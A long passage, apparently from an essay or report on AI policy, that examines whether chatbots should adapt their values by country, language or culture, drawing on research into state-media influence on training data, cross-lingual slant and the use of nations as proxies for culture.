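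The argument also depends on institutions that work, and under authoritarian rule they often don't. A government that jails its critics can make decisions, but its residents have no safe way to object to them. If a chatbot in such a country refuses to criticize the ruler, it follows local law but also removes one of the few tools people there might use to oppose that law. A defender of the government could appeal to the right of self-determination, which Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights affirms. But Article 19 of the same treaty protects freedom of expression, and the UN Human Rights Committee considers laws that penalize criticism of the authorities incompatible with Article 19, so it would be odd to use Article 1 to excuse them.

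An AI provider that complies with a censorship requirement enforces the censorship, but if it refuses, it may have to withdraw. Residents then lose the whole service, including uncontroversial help with homework and tax forms. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, companies that face conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights anyway. In practice, they have usually done this by complying as narrowly as possible and being open about it.

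The Oversight Board wants AI companies to notify users of legal restrictions, much as OpenAI has promised, and to publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, including training and fine-tuning. The second demand is more useful for a fine-tuned model like the Emirati government's, where there may be nothing to notify users about. Albergotti adds that people under strict censorship may turn to open models that run on their own devices. Those who do will escape the restrictions, so the people still subject to them will tend to be those who don't know an alternative exists.

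### Disputed borders

Localizing by territory assumes that everyone agrees on borders, and online maps have had to handle cases where people don't. Google Maps has shown viewers in India a solid border that puts all of Kashmir inside India, and viewers in most other countries a dotted line that marks the dispute. In 2019 Apple started showing Crimea as part of Russia to people using its maps in Russia. Companies also vary maps by country outside territorial conflicts and authoritarian states. Since 2025, Google Maps has called the same sea the Gulf of America for users in the United States and the Gulf of Mexico for users in Mexico, and has shown both names to everyone else.

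Companies that show different borders to viewers in different countries usually say that they take no side and obey local law. Indian law, for example, penalizes maps that contradict the official borders. Complying keeps the companies out of court, but people on each side of a dispute, who most need to understand the other side's position, see a map that confirms their own. The practice is harder to justify for a chatbot. A map has to draw the line in some style, but a paragraph can explain that India, Pakistan and China each control part of Kashmir and that their claims overlap. Under OpenAI's February policy, localization could not change the substance of that paragraph unless a law required it.

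Localizing by jurisdiction does not work for people inside a disputed territory. To decide which version a user in Simferopol should get, the service looks up her address in a database that lists it as either Russian or Ukrainian. Whoever maintains the database had to take a position on the dispute to fill in that entry, so the database cannot be used to settle it.

### Units below the state

Many jurisdictions are smaller than a country, and what a chatbot may legally do can differ between American states. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently, and Nevada prohibits AI systems that pose as mental-health providers. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI that would keep minors off ChatGPT, limit its human-like features, and stop the company from developing new models without safeguards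 approved by a third party. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) explains that OpenAI could respond to such an order by changing ChatGPT across the United States or by using location-based restrictions to change it only in Florida.

These rules govern conduct, but they also express values, in this case about whether a lonely person is better off with a machine to talk to or with nothing. They also require providers to locate users more precisely. The centre of St. Louis, Missouri, is just across the Mississippi from Illinois, and the median error in locating a mobile phone is many times the distance between them. To be certain of complying with Illinois's rule, a provider would have to apply it to a large part of Missouri as well, or ask every user for proof of address.

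Smaller units can also fit people's values better. Floridians and Californians disagree about many things, so a single American version would have to overrule one group or be vague. Regions that are home to a national minority with its own parliament have an even stronger claim to their own version. But each extra level raises the question of which level should decide which issues, the part of the boundary problem that Miller calls scope. New York City's public schools have banned certain generative AI for students, but no one thinks this lets the schools decide what the students' parents use at home.

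A federation has a recognized way to settle disputes over how far a state's authority reaches. Scribner notes that companies can challenge a state's restrictions in court and that federal law could override some of them. If Florida and OpenAI disagree, a judge whose authority both accept can rule on the dispute. India and Pakistan have no such judge for Kashmir, so a provider that localizes there has to choose a border itself or use the one each government demands in that government's country.

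## Localizing by language

Localizing by language treats everyone who writes in the same language as one unit. A chatbot can identify the language from the message itself, so it doesn't need to know the user's location. A user in Simferopol who writes in Ukrainian gets an answer in Ukrainian, whichever country a database lists for her address. Unlike localization by jurisdiction, this can happen without anyone deciding on it, because models already answer somewhat differently in different languages.

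### Why the language of a question changes the answer

A language model learns from its training text how a piece of writing is likely to continue, and most of the text that resembles a question is in the same language as the question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the dispute between Turkey and Greece over the Aegean islands, where Turkish-language documents may more often support Turkey's claims and Greek-language documents Greece's. The model's answer can therefore change with the language of the question.

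The effect has limits. The same work tested nine models on 24 political issues and varied the prompts in several ways, including by language. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same. Models differed a great deal, and Mistral's stance changed on 19 of the 24 issues.

A provider could use several signals to decide which language applies. The interface language is the one a user picks for menus and buttons. It can affect the model's values only if the provider passes it to the model, for example in a hidden instruction. The prompt language is the language of the user's message, and it can affect the answer directly. The two often differ. Many people in Manila, for example, keep their phones in English but write in Tagalog or a mixture of both. A single prompt can also contain more than one language, as when someone pastes in a Spanish lease and asks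 about it in English.

Dialect can roughly indicate where a user comes from. An Argentine writes "vos tenés" where a Mexican writes "tú tienes", but Uruguayans and Hondurans use "vos" too. A Moroccan's background is clear from a casual message in Moroccan dialect but hard to tell from a formal one in Modern Standard Arabic.

Script varies separately from spoken language. Hindi and Urdu speakers can usually hold a conversation, but they write in different scripts, and Serbian speakers use both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet. Script matters to a language model because the model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. What the model learns from one way of writing tends to carry over to another when the two share many tokens.

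### State media in the training text

The most thorough evidence about prompt language concerns politics. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, uses six linked studies to trace how government-controlled text gets into AI systems and affects their answers. The paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, but the commercial models in it date from 2023 and 2024.

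The researchers started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models, for pages that shared long sequences of words with these articles. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching pages.

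AI companies don't publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web in general.

The third study tested whether such text could cause a slant. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and further trained separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably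 than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works in ChatGPT. The copies were trained on the scripted news late, and the last text in training tends to influence models more. Commercial models are also trained on a far more varied mix of text. The effect became smaller when Waight and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions in Chinese instead of English.

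They therefore put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. For GPT-3.5, they translated the answers so that nine annotators could compare each pair without knowing which language had produced which answer. The annotators judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is about what guessing would produce. When an AI model judged the answers to questions about China, the larger models showed the stronger slant. The figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

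For the last study, the researchers looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They chose these countries so that one state's media would dominate the text in each language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, the two were about equal, or the national language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States instead.

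The comparison of 37 countries is evidence against the idea that Chinese text favours China only because people like their own country. Norwegians presumably like Norway too, but answers in Norwegian showed no such tilt. However, the comparison is only a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together.

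A reviewer for *Nature* raised nearly the opposite objection, that the result was largely to be expected from a system that imitates its training text. The researchers replied that a model uses much of the same machinery for every language. They added that the later training, which teaches a model how to behave, also carries over between languages and could have evened out the differences, but did not.

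The people who receive a language-based adaptation can therefore be quite different from the people whose values it expresses. The unit here is everyone who writes in Chinese, but the slant comes disproportionately from one government, which can publish without limit and delete what its critics write. A provider that presented its Chinese-language answers as reflecting Chinese values would partly be passing on the government's opinion of itself. OpenAI's promised notices would not reveal the slant, because no law required the slant.

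### The spillover into traditional Chinese

China's government promotes simplified characters, and its scripted news uses them. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau write in traditional characters, many of which look different from their simplified forms. One might hope this difference would keep one place's propaganda out of the answers people get from AI in another.

In the Llama experiment, the effect of training carried over into other languages. Waight and colleagues took the copies trained on scripted news and asked them about China in several languages and scripts other than simplified Chinese. The shift towards China's government was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share more tokens with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean, which shares fewer. English answers also shifted, but less. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 3.1.

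The result matters most for Taiwan. Its 23 million people elect their own government and have a free press, and Beijing claims the island as its territory. A student in Taipei who asks about China's political system in traditional characters may get an answer that leans towards Beijing because of articles that officials wrote for mainland readers. The extent of this in commercial products is less clear, because the tests of GPT and Claude compared Chinese with English and included no separate figure for traditional script.

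A provider could make a separate version for traditional Chinese characters, but doing so with a hidden instruction or a different interface would leave the trained model unchanged. Several groups in different political situations also share the script. A version that reflected opinion in Taiwan would reach users in Hong Kong, where a national security law restricts what people can say about independence.

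### Results on newer models

The researchers have since repeated some of the tests on newer systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, every commercial model they tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, on the same site, finds that the link with press freedom also persists.

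The methods changed slightly. A panel of six AI judges scored most of the newer models, and the researchers left out every question that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions in the cross-national test, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the results for DeepSeek cover a narrower and probably less contentious set of questions. The effect still appears despite better models and two more years of safety work. The Oversight Board's study of political speech used only English prompts, so it would have missed the effect.

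A company could remove the differences between a model's answers in different languages by translating every question into English first. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the effect of the state's text but leave that text in the training data. It would also make English the standard for everyone, and English training text has its own slant.

In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers asked three models at what age a child should get a particular vaccine dose. They asked in the main languages of 59 countries, without naming the country. All three models most often gave the age in the American schedule. For countries with a different schedule, GPT-4o gave the local age in an estimated 8% of cases if the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and in nearly 17% if it had 98%. Language therefore gives some information about the country, but far too little for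 a parent to rely on.

### Prompt language against stated country

Politics is a special case because governments work hard to influence what people write about it. There is less evidence on personal questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether an eldest child should take a job abroad while the parents grow old. The prompts covered ten countries. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly favours family and community) to 5 (strongly favours the individual).

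The design separates a user's language from their country, two clues that usually come together. Some prompts were in the country's main language and some in English, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India."

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| English, no country stated (United States only) | 4.23 |
| National language, no country stated | 3.94 |
| National language, country stated | 3.74 |
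| English, country stated | 3.71 |

Adding the country to a prompt in the national language lowered the average by 0.20 points, towards family and community. With the country stated, switching from English to the national language changed the average by only 0.03 points, but the models moved in opposite directions. Claude's advice became 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice also became more individualist, but by too little to rule out chance.

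Jeripity Venkata concludes that the stated country is the dominant signal. This seems plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The standardized effects behind the claim compare nine countries with a baseline from the United States alone, so they mix the effect of the prompt with differences between countries. For Claude, the confidence intervals of both effects include zero. Claude and Gemini move in opposite directions in a cleaner comparison within each country, but the movements are small, and neither p-value (0.017 and 0.034) would pass the usual correction for testing three models.

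The Nigerian results give a rough idea of the noise. Jeripity Venkata treated English as Nigeria's national language, so the Nigerian prompts with no country stated were identical to the American ones. The answers to the Nigerian prompts still scored 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the American ones. The models may have answered slightly differently the second time, or the AI judges may have caused the difference. The scoring instructions named each person's country, and a judge might read the same advice as more collectivist when it believes the person is Nigerian.

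Ten dilemmas is also a small sample, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. A phrase about family duty may sound much stronger or weaker in Hindi than in English, and a model could be reacting to that difference.

The audit's best-known result, that AI advice is 0.76 points more individualist than local values, also depends on treating each country as if it had a single culture, because Jeripity Venkata took the country's average in the World Values Survey as the right target. Some of these targets are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, the ends of the scale. A national average could only be that extreme if everybody had given the same answer, so something probably went wrong in the rescaling. Even a correct average would be an odd guide to advice. If a woman in Lucknow asks how to resist a marriage her family has arranged, the average includes the views of the people pressuring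 her, and a model that simply moved its answer towards the average would favour their wishes over hers.

The audit does show that a provider can't assume a user's own language will bring the advice closer to local custom. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, and then had them answer it as supporters of five Argentine political currents, such as Peronism. The answers still varied with the language, but in a different way. Qwen-2.5, for example, showed no clear shift between Spanish and English when it answered without a political identity, but it did for two of the five identities. So a company couldn't measure the political tilt of a model's Spanish answers once and subtract it from all of them.

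Besides propaganda and noise, language may carry useful information about the institutions its speakers live under. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, found that models' moral answers diverged more between languages than they did in control cases where institutions should make no difference. With one exception, the divergence was associated with real differences between the language communities' institutions. People who have dealt with corrupt officials write about bribes differently from people who haven't, and a model may learn from both. This would help users whose situation resembles that of the people who wrote the text more than users who share their language but live under quite different institutions.

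### Which languages match a state

The 70% threshold in the cross-national study is a convenient check of how closely a language corresponds to a state. Waight and colleagues used it to isolate the effect of one country's media, and they don't claim that it identifies a people. It measures only the share of a language's speakers who live in the country, so a language can pass even if most of the country's residents speak something else at home.

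| Language | Country with the most speakers | Share of the language's speakers who live there | Share of that country's people with it as their first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Chinese | Mainland China | About 71% | About nine in ten |
| Afrikaans | South Africa | Over 70% | About a tenth |
| Urdu | Pakistan | Over 70% | Under a tenth |
| Spanish | Mexico | About a quarter | Over nine in ten |
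| Arabic | Egypt | About a quarter | Nearly all |
| English | United States | About a fifth | Nearly four-fifths |

(The figures for Spanish, Arabic and English are rounded estimates, and the one for English includes second-language speakers.)

Japanese is a good proxy for Japan because someone writing in Japanese very probably lives there, and nearly everyone in Japan can write the language. Someone writing in Afrikaans probably lives in South Africa, but a chatbot that treated Afrikaans speakers as representative of South Africa would leave out about nine-tenths of the country, including nearly everyone whose first language is Zulu or Xhosa.

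Urdu is an even stranger case because India has more native speakers of it than Pakistan does. It presumably passes only because the count includes the many Pakistanis who learned it as a second language. An Urdu-speaking Muslim in Hyderabad, India, would then get answers that draw heavily on text from Pakistan. Something similar can happen to emigrants who write in the language of a country they left long ago.

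Spanish, Arabic and English fail the test by a wide margin. Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, but about three-quarters of all Spanish speakers live elsewhere. Spain, Colombia, Argentina and the United States each have roughly a tenth. For English, the distribution depends heavily on whether second-language speakers are counted, since they are most of the people who use it. The Kurdish woman in Berlin who writes to a chatbot in English is fairly typical of them.

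Dialect could help divide widely spoken languages. A model might recognize Egyptian Arabic and answer with Egypt in mind. But the provider would then be using dialect to infer the user's country, and an IP address is usually a better clue. The unit of localization would be residents of Egypt rather than Arabic speakers as a whole.

### Is a language community a people?

The poor match between languages and states would matter less if the speakers of each language were a people in their own right. The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder came close to this view in the late eighteenth century. He thought that a people's language stores its experience and shapes how its members think, giving each people its own character. He distrusted empires that forced many peoples under one ruler. Johann Gottlieb Fichte drew a more directly political conclusion in his *Addresses to the German Nation*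 (1808), given in Berlin under French occupation. He held that the speakers of a separate language are a separate nation with the right to govern themselves.

Ernest Renan gave the standard reply in an 1882 lecture in Paris. Language invites people to unite, he said, but it doesn't force them to. Britain and the United States share a language without being one nation, as do Spain and the countries of Spanish America, while the Swiss are one nation with several languages. The Spanish American case is especially hard for Fichte to explain, because the people who led the revolts against Spain in the early nineteenth century mostly spoke Spanish, and they fought other Spanish speakers for the right to govern separately.

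John Stuart Mill made a more modest argument for language in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought free institutions were nearly impossible in a country whose people read different newspapers in different languages, because they could not form a common public opinion. On this view, a common language helps a group govern itself because its members have to be able to argue with each other. But it is at most one condition among several, since Irish and Australian voters share a language and that is not enough reason for them to share a parliament.

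In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English as a common second language, partly because people from different countries need one to deliberate together. But he warns that when people with different first languages meet, they tend to switch to the language that the least fluent person knows best. This is considerate, but if it happens every day, the smaller language gradually goes out of use. Van Parijs therefore thinks each language community should be able to claim a territory where schools, courts and public life use its language and newcomers are expected to learn it. His main reason is equal respect, because speakers of a language that always has to give way will feel that others look down on them.

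Van Parijs's principle ties a language to a territory, but it doesn't make everyone who speaks the language part of one political unit. Dutch is the public language of both the Netherlands and Flanders, the northern half of Belgium. Under the principle, the Flemish government may require Dutch in its schools, but neither government gets a say over the other's schools. The principle also supports having a chatbot answer people in Flanders in good Dutch, and perhaps making Dutch the default there, but it doesn't determine what the chatbot should say about euthanasia or headscarves.

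People have a much stronger claim to an AI that works well in their language than to one whose values are determined by that language. An Estonian can reasonably complain if a chatbot reasons worse in Estonian than in English, and the provider can fix this without forming any view about what Estonians believe. The chatbot can also follow a language's conventions, such as when to use "tú" or "usted" in Spanish, because these belong to the language itself.

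### Who could decide for Spanish speakers

A company that wanted Spanish speakers to choose the values of its Spanish version, rather than leaving them to the accidents of its training data, would find no institution that could choose for all of them. The closest is the Association of Academies of the Spanish Language, whose 23 academies, including those of the United States and the Philippines, publish a common dictionary and grammar. In Miller's terms, the association has a wide domain but a very narrow scope. It rules on matters such as whether "solo" needs an accent, and even that ruling was disputed for years.

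The Ibero-American summits bring together heads of state and government, who have much broader powers. But the summits also include Portugal and Brazil, where most people speak Portuguese, and leave out the United States, which has more than 40 million Spanish speakers. Each leader answers at most to the voters of their own country. Arabic comes somewhat closer to having a political body, since the Arab League has 22 member states. But the League also represents governments, several of which jail people for criticizing them.

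The lack of an institution is more serious because Spanish speakers disagree on many contested questions. Argentina allows abortion on request up to the fourteenth week, while El Salvador bans it in all circumstances and has imprisoned women under that law. A single Spanish version has to respond to a pregnant nineteen-year-old in either country. If it leans towards the Argentine view, Salvadorans who support their law will see its values as foreign, and if it leans towards the Salvadoran view, most of the Spanish-speaking world will. A position between the two would match neither country's law, and no assembly has voted for it.

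In practice, the training text determines how much weight each Spanish-speaking country gets. A country counts for more if its people publish a lot of text online that is free to copy, which probably favours Spain over Bolivia and certainly over Equatorial Guinea. A company could weight countries by population instead, which would give Mexicans the largest share, but the company would then be deciding for itself that Spanish speakers should count as one electorate.

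Users can avoid language-based adaptation by writing in another language, which doesn't work when the adaptation is based on IP address. A Taiwanese engineer who reads English can ask about China's political system in both Chinese and English and compare the answers. Her grandmother, who reads only Chinese, can't do this, and she can't tell from her answer that an English speaker would have got a different one.

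## Localizing by culture

Localizing by culture treats the members of a culture as one unit, wherever they live and whatever language they write in. Culture is closer than jurisdiction or language to what most people mean when they ask an AI to respect their values. But a server can't look up a user's culture as it can look up their country from an IP address. Someone has to supply a label such as "Turkish" or "Kurdish", and someone has to decide what the label implies about a person's values.

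### How a model gets a culture

The easiest method is cultural prompting. The provider uses a hidden instruction to tell the model to answer as a person from a particular culture would, usually identifying the culture by country. One sentence can apply to millions of conversations, and the model doesn't need retraining. A user can unintentionally have a similar effect by mentioning where she is from, as in Jeripity Venkata's audit.

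A demographic profile gives the model more information about the user. The provider lists a few facts, such as age, education, occupation and region, and the model infers what people like that tend to value.

Developers who fine-tune a model on survey answers have to decide what counts as a country's answer. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the majority vote to measure how well a model fits a culture. A yes-or-no question that splits a country 51 to 49 therefore gets a single target answer, just like one that almost everybody agrees on.

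Developers can also train on text from the community, such as its newspapers, books and court records. Such text contains arguments and customs that questionnaires do not cover, but this approach is expensive. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) describes the results of attempts in Sweden and Japan as limited.

### What a country label changes

Luther and Brown tested cultural prompting on eight models with a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described national cultures by their scores on a few dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. They gave each model the survey 50 times for each of six countries and added up the gaps between the model's scores and the country's published ones. Naming the country reduced the total gap for seven of the eight models, by about 4% for GPT-4.1 and by more than 30% at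 most. It increased the gap by 27% for Llama 3.1.

France was the odd case, because asking for a French perspective moved the models' answers further from France overall. All eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. Asking for a country's perspective can therefore change a model's answers considerably without moving them towards that country.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did.

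The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the real averages across the 90 societies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about foreign customs when they find them vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a good comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model found the real difference between them in either English or Arabic.

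When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, the models' answers closely resembled those they gave for the United States but were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. The models' default seems to be their own portrayal of Americans.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that models also understate differences between countries in life satisfaction. After allowing for income, health and similar factors, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point.

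### The nation as a stand-in for culture

All these tests used a country or society as the unit, but broader research on AI and culture doesn't always. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Geographical region was the proxy for culture in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. In *CultureMINE* (2026), a later and larger survey, 72.8% of papers used language as the main proxy and 22.2% used a country or region.

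Research on values in particular mostly defines culture by country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, observe that studies comparing models with opinion surveys have mostly done so by country, and *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) calls this grouping the norm in the field. The main reason is probably convenience, because the World Values Survey and Hofstede both publish their results by country.

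Researchers' choice of cases can also make the match look better than it is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) selected 20 countries, preferring those whose main language is relatively exclusive to them. This makes it easier to study the effect of the prompt language, but it tends to leave out places where language, country and culture do not coincide. Studies also assign people to countries differently. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) sorts them by birthplace, while the European Social Survey, which Wightman and colleagues used, sorts them by residence. If the Kurdish woman in Berlin was born in Turkey, she would count as Turkish in the first and German in the second.

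Anthropologists stopped treating nations as cultures some time ago. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues examined about 20 benchmarks and found that six treated nation states as cultures. One of the six put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treated Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture". To challenge this approach, they cite the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued that colonization, migration and politics made today's nations, so there is no reason to expect a coherent culture inside each border.

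Other faults were more common. Nearly all the benchmarks drew on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male. Most relied on a few annotators to represent a whole group. Some reduced moral questions to survey scales or removed the context that people would use to answer them. Several treated the majority's judgement as the correct answer and dismissed the rest as noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues object most strongly to this last practice, because anthropologists regard disagreement as part of what a culture is.

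*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) borrows an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement and that only someone who knows the context can tell them apart. The paper concludes that only a particular answer to a particular person can be aligned with a culture, not a model as a whole. If so, no score could show in advance that a Turkish or Brazilian version of a chatbot works.

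The critics are more convincing about what is wrong than about what a provider should do, since nobody can do fieldwork for every conversation. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) may offer the most useful suggestion. It argues that survey averages are the wrong measure because members of a culture can recognize the same things as theirs despite differences in class and education. For example, a devout Pole and an atheist Pole both know that many families leave an empty place at the table on Christmas Eve. A chatbot that also knows this is better for both of them, but one that adopts the average Polish opinion about God either sides with one of them or takes a middle position that neither holds.

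### How much of the variation lies between countries

A country is a good proxy for culture only if people hold similar values within countries and different values between them. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, checked both conditions by combining 558 studies that had used Hofstede's dimensions. Only 16 to 21% of the variation lay between countries, and the rest lay within them.

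These figures are rough. Each data point is the average of one study's sample, which hides differences between individuals, so the share of variation within countries would probably be higher if measured across individuals. On the other hand, Taras and colleagues merged some countries into regions, such as the Arab states, which hides differences between those countries. The people sampled were also well educated and young, with an average age of 29.

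Some other groupings explained more of the variation in values than country did. Grouping people into seven broad occupations accounted for about half of the variation in attitudes to unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

*Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) uses answers from individuals in 76 countries to estimate how much of the variation in answers lies between groups. It compares the probability that two people picked at random answer a question differently with the same probability for two people from the same group. The between-group share is the difference between these probabilities divided by the first. This share was 7.4% for countries and averaged only 1.2% for ethnic groups within a country. The version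 published in 2017 keeps the conclusion that people differ more within ethnic groups than between them.

The method tends to produce low numbers. It treats any two different answers as equally far apart, so a 6 and a 7 on a ten-point scale count as much as a 1 and a 10. Desmet and colleagues give an example in which one group splits evenly between answers A and B, and the other between C and D. Nobody in the first group agrees with anybody in the second, yet the measure puts only a third of the variation between the groups. The 7.4% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 16 to 21% in the other study, but in both, most of the variation lies within countries.

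Suppose a provider has to guess its users' values, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 points on some scale when it uses the world average for everyone. The average squared error is then 100. If 20% of the variation lies between countries, switching to country averages reduces the average squared error to 80 and the typical error to about 8.9. In general, switching to group averages multiplies the typical error by √(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of the variation that lies between groups.

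| Basis for the guess | Share of variation between groups | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| World average | None used | 10 |
| Country average, using the figure from Desmet and colleagues | 7.4% | 9.6 |
| Country average, using a round figure from Taras and colleagues | 20% | 8.9 |
| A grouping good enough to halve the error | 75% | 5 |

(The second row treats the 7.4% as a share of variance, which is only approximately right.)

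These error figures also apply only to a provider that knows each country's true average. A model that has to estimate that average, as in the test with 90 societies, will do worse.

How much of the variation in values lies between countries depends on the question. National averages on whether homosexuality is acceptable range from near the bottom to near the top of the World Values Survey's scale, so knowing someone's country helps a good deal in predicting their answer. On other questions, people within a single city can be deeply divided. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared subgroups within Singapore and found the widest differences on religious values.

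Wightman and colleagues provide some evidence for localizing by country. They compared the answers of ten models with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, and tried to predict which people a model would agree with. Country alone predicted this about as well as 15 social traits combined, including education, income and religion, and explained 7 to 28% of the variation, depending on the model. Country and the social traits together explained up to 43%. However, on questions about abstract personal values alone, country explained much less for most models. They also measured how closely people agree with the models rather than how much people differ from each other.

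National averages can also be defended on principle. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On "Nationology"* that culture is collective by definition, so the spread of individual opinions is irrelevant. In their view, averaging removes individual noise and shows a nation's central tendency, which they compare to a gravitational field that draws people in as they grow up. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) add in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* that comparing societies and comparing individual minds are different tasks.

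National averages seem suitable for comparing societies. A modest gap between two countries' averages could help explain why their parliaments pass different laws, even if the two populations' values mostly overlap. But a chatbot talks to one person at a time, and the variation that defenders of these averages call noise includes the differences between individual users.

### Alignment by stereotyping

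If a provider can learn so little about a person from their country, it might try adding more facts. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models, using 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions. Each model answered the questions once with no information about the user and once with a profile listing age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent. The profile did not name a country, so the study tests demographic labels in general more than national cultures.

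For five of the seven models, the profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's by between 0.03 and 0.27. Zhong and colleagues then asked whether the models had got closer to the individual or only to similar people. For each group, such as people with the same education, they took the median answer to every question as the group's centre. For up to 83% of users, the model's answers were closer to this centre than the person's own answers were. When they replaced the model's answers with those of another random member of the group, the figure was about 50%, which they treat as the human baseline.

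They conclude that the models replace individuals with group prototypes, but any cautious prediction would show the same pattern. If you know only someone's group, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the group's average. A model that always gave the group's median answer would be exactly at the centre and score close to 100% on this measure, even though it might be predicting about as well as the information allows.

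The 50% baseline is also a strange target, because a model could reach it by copying a random member of the group. In the example above, guessing the country average for each user gives an average squared error of 80. Guessing the answer of a random person from the same country doubles this to 160, because that person's difference from the average adds to the user's. The typical error rises from 8.9 to 12.6, which is worse than guessing the world average for everyone.

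Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that in five models the real labels produced a significantly stronger pull than shuffled ones. This shows that the models respond to the profile, as a good statistician would, but not that they respond too strongly.

Two other results come closer to showing real stereotyping. For five of the seven models, the answers given for different groups were further apart than the real groups' answers. Caution can't explain this, since cautious guesses would bring the groups closer together. For Qwen2.5-7B, the profile made the fit worse while 69% of users were still pulled towards the centre, although the shuffling test was significant for only three of six traits. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) similarly found that, on religion and corruption, models matched the direction of human opinion but seemed to overstate how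 much people agree.

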